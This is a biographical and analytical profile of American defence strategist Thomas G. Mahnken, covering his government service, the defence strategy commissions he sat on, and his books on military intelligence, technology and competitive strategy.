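# Thomas G. Mahnken: career, government service and writings

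## Who is Thomas Mahnken, and how did he become a scholar of strategy?

Thomas G. Mahnken is an American scholar of military strategy. He is president and chief executive of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a non-profit think tank in Washington that studies US defence strategy, forces and budgets. He is also a research professor at Johns Hopkins University's School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), a graduate school in the same city. He has taught American defence strategy to military officers, helped to write it in the Pentagon, and later sat on two commissions that assessed it for Congress.

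Most public information about his career comes from official biographies, which list the same main posts but give few dates. The list below follows the current one, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Thomas G. Mahnken*, and adds dates from other records.

- Between 1991 and 1993: staff of the Gulf War Air Power Survey
- Dates unpublished: Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon
- Dates unpublished: Non-Proliferation Policy Office, Pentagon
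- 1997 to about 2016: professor at the US Naval War College, with an absence from 2006 to 2009
- 2003–04: acting director of Strategic Studies at SAIS
- 2004–05: staff of the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction
- 2006–09: Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Policy Planning
- 2010: staff of the Quadrennial Defense Review Independent Panel
- 2014: staff of the National Defense Panel
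- March 2016 to the present: president of CSBA
- 2018 and 2022 commissions: member of the National Defense Strategy Commission
- 24 years, dates unpublished: officer in the US Navy Reserve

### Strategic studies and net assessment

Strategic studies is the academic study of how states use armed force, or the threat of it, for political ends. Its usual starting point is the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who treated war as an instrument of policy. On that view, a weapon or a battle matters only if it helps one side get what it wants from the other. No single discipline covers all of this, so departments tend to be mixed. In *Organizational Culture is the Rosetta Stone of Institutional Success*, an interview for the law podcast Brungardt Law's Lagniappe, Mahnken recalled working at the Naval War College beside political scientists, economists, historians and regional specialists. He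 thinks this mixture gives a research group a real advantage over a roomful of historians "or, God help us, a group of political scientists".

Much of his own work is in net assessment, a branch of the field that compares rival military powers over the long term. Analysts study both sides, rather than only the other side as in an ordinary intelligence estimate, to judge how the balance between them is changing.

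Mahnken's remarks in the podcast supply most of the material for assessing whether American aircraft carriers could still operate near China in a war, though he did not work through the assessment himself. The analyst begins by counting what each side owns, and on carriers alone the United States is well ahead. The analyst then asks what the rival is buying and why. Mahnken sees three motives in China. The first is status, since China's leaders want what the strongest military has, including nuclear-powered carriers. The second is Taiwan, which Xi Jinping has told his forces to be ready to take in 2027. The third is to defeat particular parts of the American military, so China is buying a wide range of weapons aimed at carriers while it builds carriers of its own.

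American carriers, with their aircraft and escorts, must therefore be compared with the Chinese weapons meant to sink them and the sensors that would first have to find them, rather than with Chinese ships.

The analyst then looks at how each side thinks, trains and makes decisions. Mahnken stresses this step, and says that he and his colleagues try to understand Chinese and Russian strategy-making on its own terms, partly to avoid seeing only what they expect to see. Next, the analyst examines trends, which are easy to misread. His interviewer pointed out that defence had fallen from 11% of Chinese government spending in 2000 to about 5%. Mahnken replied that the share had shrunk because the economy had grown so fast, and that defence spending itself had risen markedly. Finally, the analyst judges where each side is strong or weak, and which of those strengths will last. For example, if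 an anti-ship missile costs a small fraction of what the ship costs, time may favour the side with fewer ships.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, looks 20 to 30 years ahead, often with help from outside contractors. Its governing directive requires it to compare American military capabilities with those of other countries to identify threats and opportunities early. Andrew Marshall ran the office from its founding until January 2015, when he was 93. Mahnken was the guest on an episode about Marshall in a podcast series from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. According to the episode's notes, *Andrew Marshall*, Marshall had spent 25 years at the RAND Corporation, where researchers developed ways to analyse the long competition with the Soviet Union, before Henry Kissinger recruited him to apply them at the National Security Council.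 He worked across disciplines and questioned everything, including past successes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the office in 2025 and later restored it with a smaller budget.

### Education

Mahnken traces his interest in strategy to his childhood in Del Mar, a seaside town north of San Diego. His father had been a Marine aviator in the Second World War and later worked on the Atlas missile programme, and his mother had worked for the Navy during the war. Mahnken read history from an early age and, unlike most of his friends, decided early what he wanted to do.

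Mahnken went to the University of Southern California in the 1980s, partly for its School of International Relations and partly for a programme in defence and strategic studies he remembers as outstanding. He told Brungardt Law's Lagniappe that his first class in the subject was like "entering a whole new world". According to the Navy Department Library's *Thomas G. Mahnken* (2017), he graduated summa cum laude in history and international relations, with a certificate in defence and strategic studies. He regrets that lively debate about national security has since moved from places like Southern California towards Washington and the north-east, and he dates much of that decline to the end of the Cold War.

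From there he moved to SAIS for a master's degree, left to work for a while, and came back for a doctorate. The official biographies don't give dates for either degree, and he does not name his employer between the two. A list of participants in a study of the lessons of the 1991 Gulf War includes a Thomas Mahnken at SRS Technologies, a private company, so he may well have worked there for some of that time.

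Johns Hopkins accepted his doctoral dissertation, "Piercing the Fog of Peace: US Intelligence and Foreign Military Innovation, 1918–1941", in 1997. The title adapts the phrase "fog of war", which describes the uncertainty commanders face in battle, to peacetime. Between the world wars, several armed forces were developing new ways of fighting, especially with tanks and aircraft, and American intelligence officers had to judge which of these would matter before any major war had tested them. The research later became his first book. He also held a National Security Fellowship at Harvard's John M. Olin Institute for Strategic Studies, but its dates are unavailable.

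### The Gulf War Air Power Survey

Before finishing his dissertation, Mahnken worked on the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a large official study of the air campaign against Iraq, which ran from 16 January to 28 February 1991. Donald Rice, the Secretary of the Air Force, wanted an independent account of the campaign, and work began that August under Eliot Cohen, a professor at SAIS. According to the foreword to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey, Volume I* (1993), Cohen's staff of civilian and military analysts worked in task forces divided by subject and produced five volumes and a summary report. They wanted to give others a body of evidence to start from. They did not attempt a definitive history, because they had no access to Iraqi records, or a list of lessons. Cohen let the task forces reach different conclusions where the evidence allowed it.

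The planning report found that the air planners had prepared the first 48 hours of the campaign in extraordinary detail but the last two phases in surprisingly little. Relations between planners and intelligence analysts were poor. The analysts often lacked detailed or timely information on Iraq, and the planners shut them out of much of the work. Mahnken's dissertation dealt with a similar problem, what intelligence officers know about a foreign military and what their own side does with that knowledge, but there is no evidence that one work led to the other.

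The survey also contains a published net assessment. In the operations report of the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey, Volume II* (1993), the historian Williamson Murray spent a whole chapter comparing the opposing sides before describing the fighting. Its maps show Iraq's terrain, population, air bases and air-defence command network, and the reach of its anti-aircraft missiles and guns.

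Mahnken's role on the survey is unclear. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments lists him as a member of the staff, but he was not a task force chief, and he is not named among the principal authors and contributors of the reports on planning, on operations, and on weapons, tactics and training. He may have worked with Barry Watts, the survey's chief for operations and effects. The two later wrote about the war in *What the Gulf War Can (and Cannot) Tell Us about the Future* (Mahnken and Watts, 1997), an article for *International Security*, but this doesn't prove that they worked together in 1991.

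The survey brought him close to people and institutions that recur throughout his career. Cohen taught at SAIS. Marshall sat on the review committee with Paul Nitze, after whom SAIS is now named, and Philip Merrill, after whom its centre for strategic studies is now named. Murray began his research on a fellowship at the Naval War College.

### Early government work and first articles

Mahnken's two other early government jobs are even less well documented. He worked for Marshall's Office of Net Assessment, according to his CSBA biography and *Thomas G. Mahnken*, a note from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. Neither source gives his dates or duties there. The CSBA biography also lists the Non-Proliferation Policy Office, part of the Secretary of Defense's staff, which dealt with policy on the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological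 weapons and the missiles that carry them. Outsiders cannot say what he contributed to either office, which is not surprising for the Office of Net Assessment, since much of its work is classified.

In *War in the Information Age*, an essay for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Mahnken (1995) argued that microprocessors and information technology would bring about a "revolution in military affairs" over the next few decades. By this he meant a change in the tools and conduct of war, and eventually in its nature. He thought long-range precision weapons and attacks on information might let one side win by paralysing the other instead of wearing it down. Many American defence writers held some version of this view after the Gulf War. By 1998 he was asking, in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, whether an enemy could use such weapons to keep American forces out of a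 region altogether. He now dates his warnings about China to the late 1990s, and complains that they have had too little effect.

### Teaching at the Naval War College and SAIS

Mahnken joined the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, as a professor of strategy in 1997, the year he earned his doctorate. He has never taught undergraduates; the college gives advanced education to serving officers, most of them well into their careers.

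Biographies differ slightly on how long he stayed. The Navy Department Library gives 20 years, while *Thomas G. Mahnken*, a contributor note in The National Interest, gives "nearly 20". Either figure fits a start in 1997 and a departure around 2016, but only if it includes his three years in the Pentagon. He probably taught there for closer to 16 years. He held the Jerome E. Levy Chair of Economic Geography and National Security by 10 May 2012, when he testified in a private capacity at a hearing on Chinese innovation (Mahnken, 2012, *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). In 2016 he received the Department of the Navy's Superior Civilian Service Medal, which would fit with his leaving a Navy college that year.

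Mahnken's work at SAIS overlapped with his job in Newport, so the years at the two schools cannot simply be added together. He was acting director of SAIS's Strategic Studies programme in the academic year 2003–04 and then a visiting fellow at its Philip Merrill Center until 2006. Those dates rest on a single biographical note from about 2014, but his own recollection supports them. He recalls taking a teaching post at SAIS more than 20 years ago for what he thought would be one year. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Thomas G. Mahnken*, a note on one of its authors, lists him as both a professor in Newport and a visiting scholar in Washington.

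Mahnken is now a senior research professor at SAIS's Merrill Center. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports in its profile *Thomas Mahnken* that he directed the centre's Advanced Strategy Program while running CSBA. Some online profiles call him a professor of practice and co-director of a master's programme, but his official biographies use neither title.

### The Navy Reserve and the "hallway"

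Mahnken was also a part-time officer in the US Navy Reserve for 24 years, with tours in Iraq and Kosovo. The U.S. Naval Institute lists him as a commander, equivalent to an Army lieutenant colonel, while he was teaching in Newport and visiting SAIS. None of his biographies describes what he did on either tour.

Mahnken explains how these jobs fit together with advice he received many years ago. He told Brungardt Law's Lagniappe that life is like walking down a hallway where doors open from time to time. The important decisions are whether to go through the open doors, and there is little point in trying to force a locked one. When the Navy Reserve rejected his first application, he moved on, and it accepted him the next time he applied. He had always admired the Naval War College and has never regretted saying yes to it.

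Mahnken's account is modest, perhaps too modest. Some of those opportunities were closely connected, and his studies at SAIS and work on Cohen's survey had already placed him well for them. He also says he turned down a number of other offers, though he does not name them. He remembers the Pentagon call that led to his 2006 appointment as more or less unexpected.

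## What did he do in the Pentagon and on government commissions?

After a call from the Pentagon, Mahnken became Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Policy Planning in August 2006 and served until the Bush administration ended in January 2009. The starting month comes from his Stimson Center essay, *The Origins of the Minerva Initiative*.

### The Policy Planning post

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy is the Secretary's main civilian adviser on strategy and on military relations with other countries. Eric Edelman, a former ambassador, held the post in 2006. Assistant secretaries rank below the under secretary, followed by deputy assistant secretaries and then the staff who do most of the drafting. Many deputy assistant secretaries are responsible for a region or a subject such as nuclear weapons, while Policy Planning works on long-range strategy for the whole department. It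 helps write the main strategy documents and turn them into guidance for the people who prepare war plans and decide which forces to build.

Mahnken arrived during a reorganization of the Pentagon's policy office. Late that August, Edelman announced new regional divisions and put functions that cut across regions under one chief, according to the Pentagon's own news service (Garamone, 2006, *Pentagon to Reorganize Policy Shop, Improve Cooperation*).

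Mahnken told Brungardt Law's Lagniappe that "action officers", the entry-level staff, produced about 80% of the policy organisation's value in his day. He said that he and the managers below him added a little more and made sure the action officers got into the right meetings. The 80% is only his impression, but it is a reason to be wary of crediting a Pentagon document to one official. When his staff hesitated to contradict their superiors, he used to remind them that they didn't live in Stalin's Russia and that the worst they faced was a brusque reply.

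### The 2006 Quadrennial Defense Review

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments says that Mahnken, as deputy assistant secretary, "helped craft" the 2006 Quadrennial Defense Review (QDR) and the 2008 National Defense Strategy. The claim about the QDR does not fit the dates.

The QDR was a review of strategy, forces and budgets that Congress then required every four years. The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2006) is dated 6 February 2006, and according to its preface the department's leaders worked on it throughout 2005. Mahnken started his post six months after it came out.

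He may have contributed from outside, since he was then a professor in Newport and a visiting fellow at SAIS. Or "helped craft" may loosely describe work on the follow-up. The review's leaders ordered further "roadmaps" on subjects that included irregular warfare, intelligence and building up the forces of partner countries, and he could well have worked on those after arriving as a planning official that August. No available record shows whether he worked on the review itself, so it is safer not to count it among his Pentagon work.

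The review set four priorities: defeating terrorist networks, defending the American homeland, influencing countries "at strategic crossroads", and keeping weapons of mass destruction away from hostile states and groups. Officials had Russia, China and India in mind as the crossroads countries, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense review addresses uncertain, unpredictable world*.

The Pentagon also revised its force-sizing standard, the rule for how many wars the military must be able to fight at once. The military still had to be able to fight two major conflicts at nearly the same time, but officials now wanted one of them to be a long irregular campaign, against insurgents or terrorists instead of a regular army. Most commentators thought the document a "mixed bag", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Quadrennial Defense Review and U.S. Defense Policy, 2006-2025*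 (2006).

### Robert Gates and the 2008 National Defense Strategy

The second claim is much more plausible. Robert Gates became Secretary of Defense in December 2006 and signed the new strategy in early June 2008. By then, Mahnken had been in charge of policy planning for almost two years. The Pentagon published the strategy only in July, after the trade news site Inside Defense had posted all 23 pages.

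In the Department of Defense's *National Defense Strategy* (2008), Gates made winning the "Long War" against violent extremist movements the country's central objective, and skill in irregular warfare the Pentagon's top priority. He added that the United States had to prepare for other kinds of war too. American predominance in conventional warfare was "not unchallenged", but the department expected to sustain it for the medium term. It would therefore keep investing in countering irregular threats "while examining areas where we can assume greater risk".

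Its line on China was more guarded. The department expected China to keep buying weapons that could hold American forces at a distance. It planned to influence China's choices through dialogue and to hedge in case that failed, spending limited money in ways that favoured lasting American advantages. This approach resembles competitive strategy, which sets one's enduring strengths against a rival's weaknesses. Mahnken later edited a book on the subject. He may have written the passage, but the document names no drafters, and anyone who knew Andrew Marshall's work would have been familiar with the idea.

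The dispute was over the sentence about risk. The newsletter *Inside the Pentagon* reported in June that the chiefs of the four military services had "non-concurred", or formally withheld their agreement, because the strategy carried "too much risk". That report survives in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Conventional Un-Wisdom* (2008), a hostile editorial. Inside Defense later wrote that Gates had overruled the chiefs. The newsletter and the news site have the same publisher, so their accounts count as a single report. The published strategy promises only to examine where the department could take more risk, which is milder than the dispute suggests.

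The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, so it had an obvious interest in fighters and bombers, but its argument was serious. Large wars may look unlikely because American conventional strength deters them. If so, neglecting that strength would make them more likely.

Gates explained his reasoning in a speech at the National Defense University at the end of September. Garamone (2008), in *Balance at heart of national defense strategy, Gates says*, does not record him mentioning the chiefs, but the speech answers their objection. Gates wanted to balance winning the current wars with preparing for others. He had complained of "next-war-itis", a preoccupation with future conflicts, but he now said he had never opposed preparing for them. He worried that conventional programmes had powerful backers in the Pentagon while the needs of troops in Iraq and Afghanistan had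 few. These programmes aimed for a 99% solution over several years, but the troops needed 75% solutions within months.

He also thought the United States could take the risk. Its battle fleet was larger by tonnage than the next 13 navies combined, and 11 of those navies belonged to allies or partners. He conceded that Russia's invasion of Georgia the previous month had shown that traditional military power still mattered.

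Mahnken's view of the dispute is unknown. He told Brungardt Law's Lagniappe that Gates is among the people he has most respected working for, but he did not mention the strategy. He received the Secretary of Defense Medal for Outstanding Public Service in 2009, the year he left, and the Navy's civilian medal in 2016.

### The Minerva Initiative

There is better evidence that Mahnken had a personal role in the Minerva Initiative, a Pentagon programme that funds university research in social science, although much of it is his own testimony. In his essay for the Stimson Center, he writes that he and Abram Shulsky, an adviser to Edelman, were mainly responsible for designing and launching the programme.

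Edelman, Shulsky and Marshall had been among those who saw that the country lacked expertise on its new security problems. The first proposals were for a research centre, modelled on RAND, that would study China and Islam and draw on disciplines the Pentagon had neglected, such as anthropology. Gates liked the aim but thought a new centre would be too expensive and was unlikely to get through Congress, so his officials turned the idea into a programme of university grants.

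In January 2008 Mahnken and a few colleagues met leaders of the Association of American Universities. The talks confirmed a plan for the Pentagon to award some grants through its existing university research programme and for the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, to handle others. Mahnken considers the foundation's grants critical because they reached social scientists who were wary of dealing with the Pentagon directly.

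Gates announced the programme that April. It covered Chinese military technology, the captured archives of Saddam Hussein's government and records of terrorist groups, religion and ideology, and the neglected disciplines. The two channels drew nearly 450 proposals. In January 2009 the Pentagon announced its first seven grants, worth up to $50 million in total, for teams from at least 16 institutions.

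Pentagon money might influence what scholars study. Gates promised to welcome different views "regardless of whether those views are critical of the Department's efforts", but he chose the research subjects.

Mahnken calls Minerva a modest success and thinks it would have achieved more with extra money and steadier attention from senior leaders. His main example of its value is inexpensive research on Chinese defence innovation. He co-edited one of the books he cites for this, so he is not a neutral judge.

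Mahnken argued in *Bridging the Gap Between the Worlds of Ideas and Action* (2010), an article for the journal *Orbis*, that the Second World War gave a generation of scholars experience of public service, and that they went on to do research useful to policymakers in the early Cold War. The Vietnam War split scholars and policymakers. Mahnken saw signs of a new phase, and thought universities and the country would both gain if scholars worked more on questions that policymakers care about.

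In the later essay, Mahnken explains why the gap persists. Scholars get credit for publishing and being cited, while officials may have to settle for seeing an idea adopted. Scholars look for elegant explanations of the past, while officials have to act quickly on few facts. He thinks universities too often teach theory and methods that matter to other academics but not to most students, who will work outside academia. He also blames the government, which let its own expertise on Russia decline after the Soviet collapse and missed it once Vladimir Putin began using force abroad.

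### Staff work and advisory boards

In 2004–05, before he joined the Pentagon, Mahnken was on the staff of the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. President Bush set up the commission after American forces failed to find the weapons that intelligence agencies had reported in Iraq. It concluded that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about those weapons.

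In 2010 he joined the staff of the Quadrennial Defense Review Independent Panel, which gave Congress a second opinion on that year's review. He also worked for the National Defense Panel, which did the same for the 2014 review. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments lists all three posts without describing his duties. Staff on such panels research and draft, but the members decide the conclusions, so the reports are poor evidence of his own opinions.

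He has also sat on the Army Science Board, which advises the Army on science and technology, and on the Board of Visitors of Marine Corps University.

### The 2018 commission

Congress later replaced the QDR with the National Defense Strategy and appointed a commission of outside experts to judge the 2018 version. Mahnken was now a member, so he shared responsibility for the commission's findings.

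The 2018 strategy had turned the Pentagon's attention from terrorism to China and Russia. It had also lowered the force-sizing standard to fighting one major war while deterring attacks elsewhere. The commissioners concluded that the country's security was at greater risk than at any time in decades and that American military superiority had eroded "to a dangerous degree". They complained of a lack of new operational concepts, or ideas about how forces would fight China or Russia. They recommended that the base defence budget, which then left out most war costs, grow by an average of 3–5% a year above inflation, which would compound to 16–28% over five years.

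The budget did not grow consistently at that rate. The commission's successor, the Commission on the National Defense Strategy, reported in 2024 that increases from Congress in 2022 and 2023 and a change in how the Pentagon counted war funding lifted spending above the 3% line, but that projections for later years were flat.

### The 2022 commission and war in several theatres

Congress set up the second commission as an independent body to assess the 2022 strategy, with analytic and administrative help from RAND, according to RAND's *All Elements of National Power* (2024). In *Senate Hearing 118-754*, Senator Jack Reed said its mandate also covered the Pentagon's efforts to carry out the strategy. Jane Harman, a former Democratic congresswoman, led the eight-member commission, and Edelman, Mahnken's old boss, was her deputy. The commission began work in April 2023 and released its report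 on 29 July 2024. The report was unanimous, so Mahnken endorsed all of it, but outsiders cannot tell which parts he wrote.

The commissioners called the threats to the United States the most serious since 1945 and judged the country unprepared for a major war. They found that American industry could not make enough weapons and ammunition for the United States and its allies, especially in a long war. They also wrote that China had "largely negated" the American military advantage in the western Pacific through two decades of focused investment. During that period, in 2008, the Pentagon thought its conventional lead was safe for the medium term. The service chiefs' reported warning seems more justified in hindsight, though Gates had two wars to fight and the strategy never defined "medium term".

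The 2022 strategy had kept the one-war standard, and the commissioners thought it out of date. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now help one another, so a war with one could easily spread or tempt another to attack elsewhere. The commissioners quoted a defence strategist's warning that a force able to fight only one war is in effect "a zero-conflict force", because a president who used it would have nothing left for the rest of the world. They proposed a "Multiple Theater Force Construct", under which the military would be large enough to do all of these things at once:

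- defend the United States, maintain strategic deterrence and a global presence, prevent mass-casualty terrorism and respond to small crises
- lead the effort to deter China in the western Pacific, with real help from allies, and win if deterrence fails
- lead NATO's planning and forces to deter Russia or, if necessary, defeat it
- work with partners in the Middle East to defend against Iran

This differs from the old two-war standard, as Harman and Edelman explained in one of the interviews in the National Institute for Public Policy's *An Interview with ADM Charles Richard, USN (Ret.)* (2024). The Pentagon designed the old standard for separate wars against weaker "rogue states" such as Iran and North Korea. The new one allows for connected wars against major powers, and they compared today's group of adversaries with the Axis of the Second World War.

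The commissioners criticised the Pentagon's "byzantine" procurement and fear of risk nearly as strongly as the size of its forces. They held up Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, as a better example. When discussing how new operational concepts can drive innovation, they cited a report Mahnken had written with two colleagues.

### The argument over spending

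The commissioners asked Congress to lift the spending caps it had passed in 2023 and immediately approve extra money for the defence industry. They wanted the 2025 budget to grow by at least the 3–5% above inflation that the 2018 commission had recommended. From 2027, they wanted spending to move towards the level of national effort of the Cold War, when the Pentagon's budget ranged from 4.9% to 16.9% of GDP, compared with 3.0% in 2025. In an economy of about $29 trillion, even the bottom of the Cold War range would cost roughly $550 billion more a year.

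Breaking Defense's *National Defense Commission* (2024) called the new force standard the boldest recommendation, but the spending is easier to dispute. On the podcast Brungardt Law's Lagniappe, the interviewer suggested to Mahnken that the United States might already be overspending, because defence takes more than 10% of its government budget, against 2–6% in countries such as Canada, France and Japan. Mahnken replied that share of national income is a fairer measure, since many European governments spend more on social programmes. By that measure the United States spends just over 3%, about what it spent under Bill Clinton, in what he considers a much more dangerous world. He also took a more specific position than the commission's, saying that if Washington wants its allies to reach 5%, it "should probably get to 5%" too.

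This argument has a weakness that Mahnken himself raised about China's budget. Spending as a share of the economy can mislead when the economy has grown. The American economy is far larger than it was in the Cold War, so 3% of it buys more than 3% did then. A low share suggests that the country could afford to spend more, but it does not show that it needs to.

The need for more spending has to come from the threat, and the evidence for that is less certain than the commissioners made it sound. They put China's military spending at up to $711 billion a year, but acknowledged in a footnote that other estimates are lower. In another footnote they quoted the analyst Michael Mazarr, who thinks bureaucracy, more than the level of spending, is arguably the biggest obstacle to an effective defence. Harman and Edelman accepted in their National Institute for Public Policy interview that the Pentagon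 could use its existing budget better, but said facing several powerful adversaries would also take more money.

The Commission on the National Defense Strategy rejected some strategists' proposal to limit defence spending by concentrating on a single rival or region. It considered this approach fundamentally flawed for a country with interests and commitments around the world. The commission reminded Congress that Cold War defence budgets had relied on top income tax rates above 70%, and it asked for new taxes and entitlement reforms alongside the extra spending.

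## What do his main books argue, and what has he edited?

Mahnken wrote two of the eight books that the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA) credits to him as author. He edited or co-edited the other six, which consist mostly of chapters by other people. The table also includes a ninth book, a reader for students that is not on the CSBA's list.

| Book | Published | His role |
|---|---|---|
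| *Uncovering Ways of War* | 2002 | Author |
| *Technology and the American Way of War Since 1945* | 2008 | Author |
| *Strategic Studies: A Reader* | 2008 | Co-editor, with Joseph Maiolo |
| *Competitive Strategies for the 21st Century* | 2012 | Editor |
| *Strategy in Asia* | 2014 | Co-editor, with Dan Blumenthal |
| *Arms Races in International Politics* | 2016 | Co-editor, with Joseph Maiolo and David Stevenson |
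| *The Gathering Pacific Storm* | 2018 | Co-editor, with Tai Ming Cheung |
| *Net Assessment and Military Strategy* | 2020 | Editor |
| *Learning the Lessons of Modern War* | 2020 | Editor |

### Uncovering Ways of War

Mahnken's first book grew out of his dissertation on American intelligence between the world wars. Other countries were developing new ways of fighting, such as carrier aviation, amphibious landings and the use of tanks with other arms. He asked how much of this American officers noticed and why they missed the rest.

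The Army and the Navy each had an intelligence organisation that relied on attachés, officers posted to embassies to report on foreign forces. A NYMAS Newsletter reviewer, quoted on the distributor's page for Mahnken's *Uncovering Ways of War*, thought the American attaché system was probably the most extensive of any great power's.

Mahnken examined nine cases from Japan, Germany and Britain, and the results were mixed. According to Forest (2003), in *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years*, the Americans missed some innovations completely, and in other cases collected accurate information without seeing why it mattered. Mahnken credited Army and Navy intelligence with a number of successes on little money and few staff, whereas earlier historians had generally thought both ineffective.

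He also found that some kinds of innovation were easier to see than others:

- Intelligence officers were more likely to keep watch on established weapons than to search for new ones.
- They noticed small changes to weapons that had proved themselves in war more readily than technology and doctrine that nobody had yet tried in combat.
- They recognised innovation more easily in areas their own services were exploring than in areas those services had ignored or rejected.

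Mahnken attributes much of this to organisational culture, because intelligence agencies rely heavily on past experience. Practical knowledge also matters, because an officer whose own service is experimenting with tanks knows what to ask when he watches someone else's.

Japanese landing craft were one of the successes. Japan landed troops from the sea during its war in China, where American officers could watch. In 1937, near Shanghai, Marine lieutenant Victor Krulak photographed Japanese boats with bows that dropped to form a ramp. The US Marines were already working on how to land on a defended beach. Forest reports that observation of these landings influenced the design of American landing craft. Nearly everything favoured the observers, since the Japanese were using the boats in combat, in plain view, for a task that interested the Americans.

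The failure involved Japan's Type 93 torpedo, which ran on compressed oxygen. It was faster than any other known torpedo, with a much longer range and a larger warhead. In 1940 a Japanese informant gave details of it to the American naval attaché in Tokyo. According to Cox (2017) in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, a history for the US Navy, the Office of Naval Intelligence vouched for the source and passed the report to the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons. The bureau dismissed it because its officers did not believe Japan could have built a better torpedo than theirs, and they thought compressed oxygen too dangerous to use. Cox counts seven American cruisers and nine destroyers among the ships the torpedo later hit.

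The Americans had ruled out the oxygen torpedo themselves, so they found it hard to believe that someone else had made it work. This happened even though torpedoes were an established weapon, the kind they usually watched. The attaché and the intelligence office did their jobs, and better spying would not have changed the bureau's mind, so it is misleading to call this a failure of intelligence gathering.

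Both examples come from Japan, so Japanese secrecy cannot fully explain American mistakes, though Mahnken thinks it did a lot of damage in combination with American preconceptions. Historians before 1990 tended to blame racism. In Germany, capable attachés on good terms with German officers learned some closely held secrets, and their reports, together with information from Britain, helped shape the organisation and doctrine of American tank forces. But the Americans never properly understood German air doctrine or missile programmes.

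Reviewers liked the book. Forest, who taught at West Point, praised its extensive archival research and made no serious objection. The distributor's extracts are also favourable, as one would expect, though the *International History Review*'s "useful, readable survey" sounds cooler than the others.

In a later thesis, *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*, Justin Pyke re-examined American assessments of Japanese air and naval power and considered how much these mistakes mattered (Pyke, 2016). He found that the Americans judged Japanese tactics and technology badly but Japan's weak strategic and industrial position very well. Because they planned to win a long war of attrition, he considers the accurate judgements far more important than the mistaken ones. Pyke (2017) also points out that the Americans failed to appreciate Japan's air power in 1941 even though they had treated Japan as a main rival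 since 1918 and aimed most of their intelligence effort at it.

This limits the lesson for today but does not refute Mahnken, who was asking about new ways of fighting rather than who would win. The United States could survive nasty surprises at sea because it could outbuild Japan. A country that could not outbuild its enemy would have more to fear from such surprises.

The book also deals with only one kind of error, overlooking something real. Two years after it came out, Mahnken joined the staff of the commission on Iraq's weapons. In Iraq's case, the agencies had made the opposite mistake by reporting weapons that did not exist.

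### Technology and the American Way of War Since 1945

Mahnken's second book is about the American armed services. He accepts that technology influenced them but argues that they adapted it to their own needs. In his account, how each service did so depended on its culture, meaning its accumulated experience, doctrine, officer education and even ceremonies.

Nuclear weapons in the 1950s are a good test because they were about as revolutionary as a technology can be. Under President Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation, the United States threatened to answer Communist attacks with nuclear weapons. This suited the Air Force, which had the long-range bombers, but the other services struggled to justify themselves. Tovy's (2012) review of *Technology and the American Way of War since 1945* describes how they coped.

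The Army shrank, and to show that ground troops still had a place in a nuclear war, it armed them with small nuclear weapons, including short-range missiles, mines and artillery shells. The Navy's new enemy was a land power with no great fleet to fight, so the Navy developed the Polaris nuclear missile and nuclear-powered submarines to carry it. Both services kept their traditional ways of fighting, and the competition between them for money and equipment made them less alike.

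That affects joint operations, in which the services fight as one force. Tovy, a historian at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, considers the book a useful introduction to why joint operations are so difficult. If the services differ in culture, a common doctrine will not be enough.

Tovy objects mainly to Mahnken's treatment of aircraft carriers. As he reads Mahnken, the services had to find new technology to stay relevant in the nuclear age, and carriers lost their leading place to missile submarines. Tovy replies that because each superpower could destroy the other, they competed in conventional weapons too, and carriers proved ideal for crises in which nobody wanted to use a nuclear bomb. They could bring aircraft close to a crisis without needing a base in another country. They were the first American ships to respond to North Korea's attack in 1950, and six were in the region during the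 Taiwan Strait crisis of August 1958.

The objection is fair, but it weakens the idea that nuclear weapons made older forces obsolete more than it weakens Mahnken's main argument. A navy that keeps its favourite ship and finds new reasons for having it is behaving much as he would predict. But if culture explains both why one service adopts a new weapon and why another clings to an old one, it can explain almost anything after the event. The argument is stronger where a historian can first describe a service's culture and then show that the service made choices its rivals did not. Mahnken does not appear to have replied to Tovy in print.

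Other reviewers liked the book more. HistoryNet's *Technology and the American Way of War Since 1945* recommends it as the starting point for studying American strategy since the Second World War. That is generous, given that Tovy describes the book as resting on secondary sources. Roland (2010), a historian of technology at Duke University, reviewed it for *Technology and Culture*. A bookseller's page for the paperback, Mahnken (2010), *Technology and the American Way of War Since 1945*, quotes him as calling it "a practitioner's account" with a historian's insight. Tovy admits that the book can look like a catalogue of weapons, but thinks a careful reader will find the argument.

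Mahnken still holds this view. He told Brungardt Law's Lagniappe that organisational culture is "the Rosetta Stone" for understanding much of what goes on in organisations, and that he has continued to rely on his early research into the cultures of the American services. He now sees similar cultural differences between defence companies that look alike from outside.

### Competitive Strategies for the 21st Century

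The central idea of *Competitive Strategies for the 21st Century* (Mahnken, 2012) is that habits can also be a weakness for a rival to exploit. Mahnken edited the book from the papers of a 2010 conference at the Naval War College. Its 19 contributors discuss how the United States could compete with China over the long term. Several of them had worked for Andrew Marshall and owe much of the approach to him.

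The political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen explains in an early chapter how setting one's strengths against a rival's weaknesses is meant to work in peacetime. Large, long-established organisations react to threats in routine ways, even when this is wasteful. Someone who knows a rival's routines well enough can therefore trigger them and let the rival waste its own money. Hoffman (2013), reviewing *Competitive Strategies for the 21st Century*, traces the concept to business strategists such as Michael Porter of Harvard and describes the aim as getting the opponent "to invest in the game we want to play".

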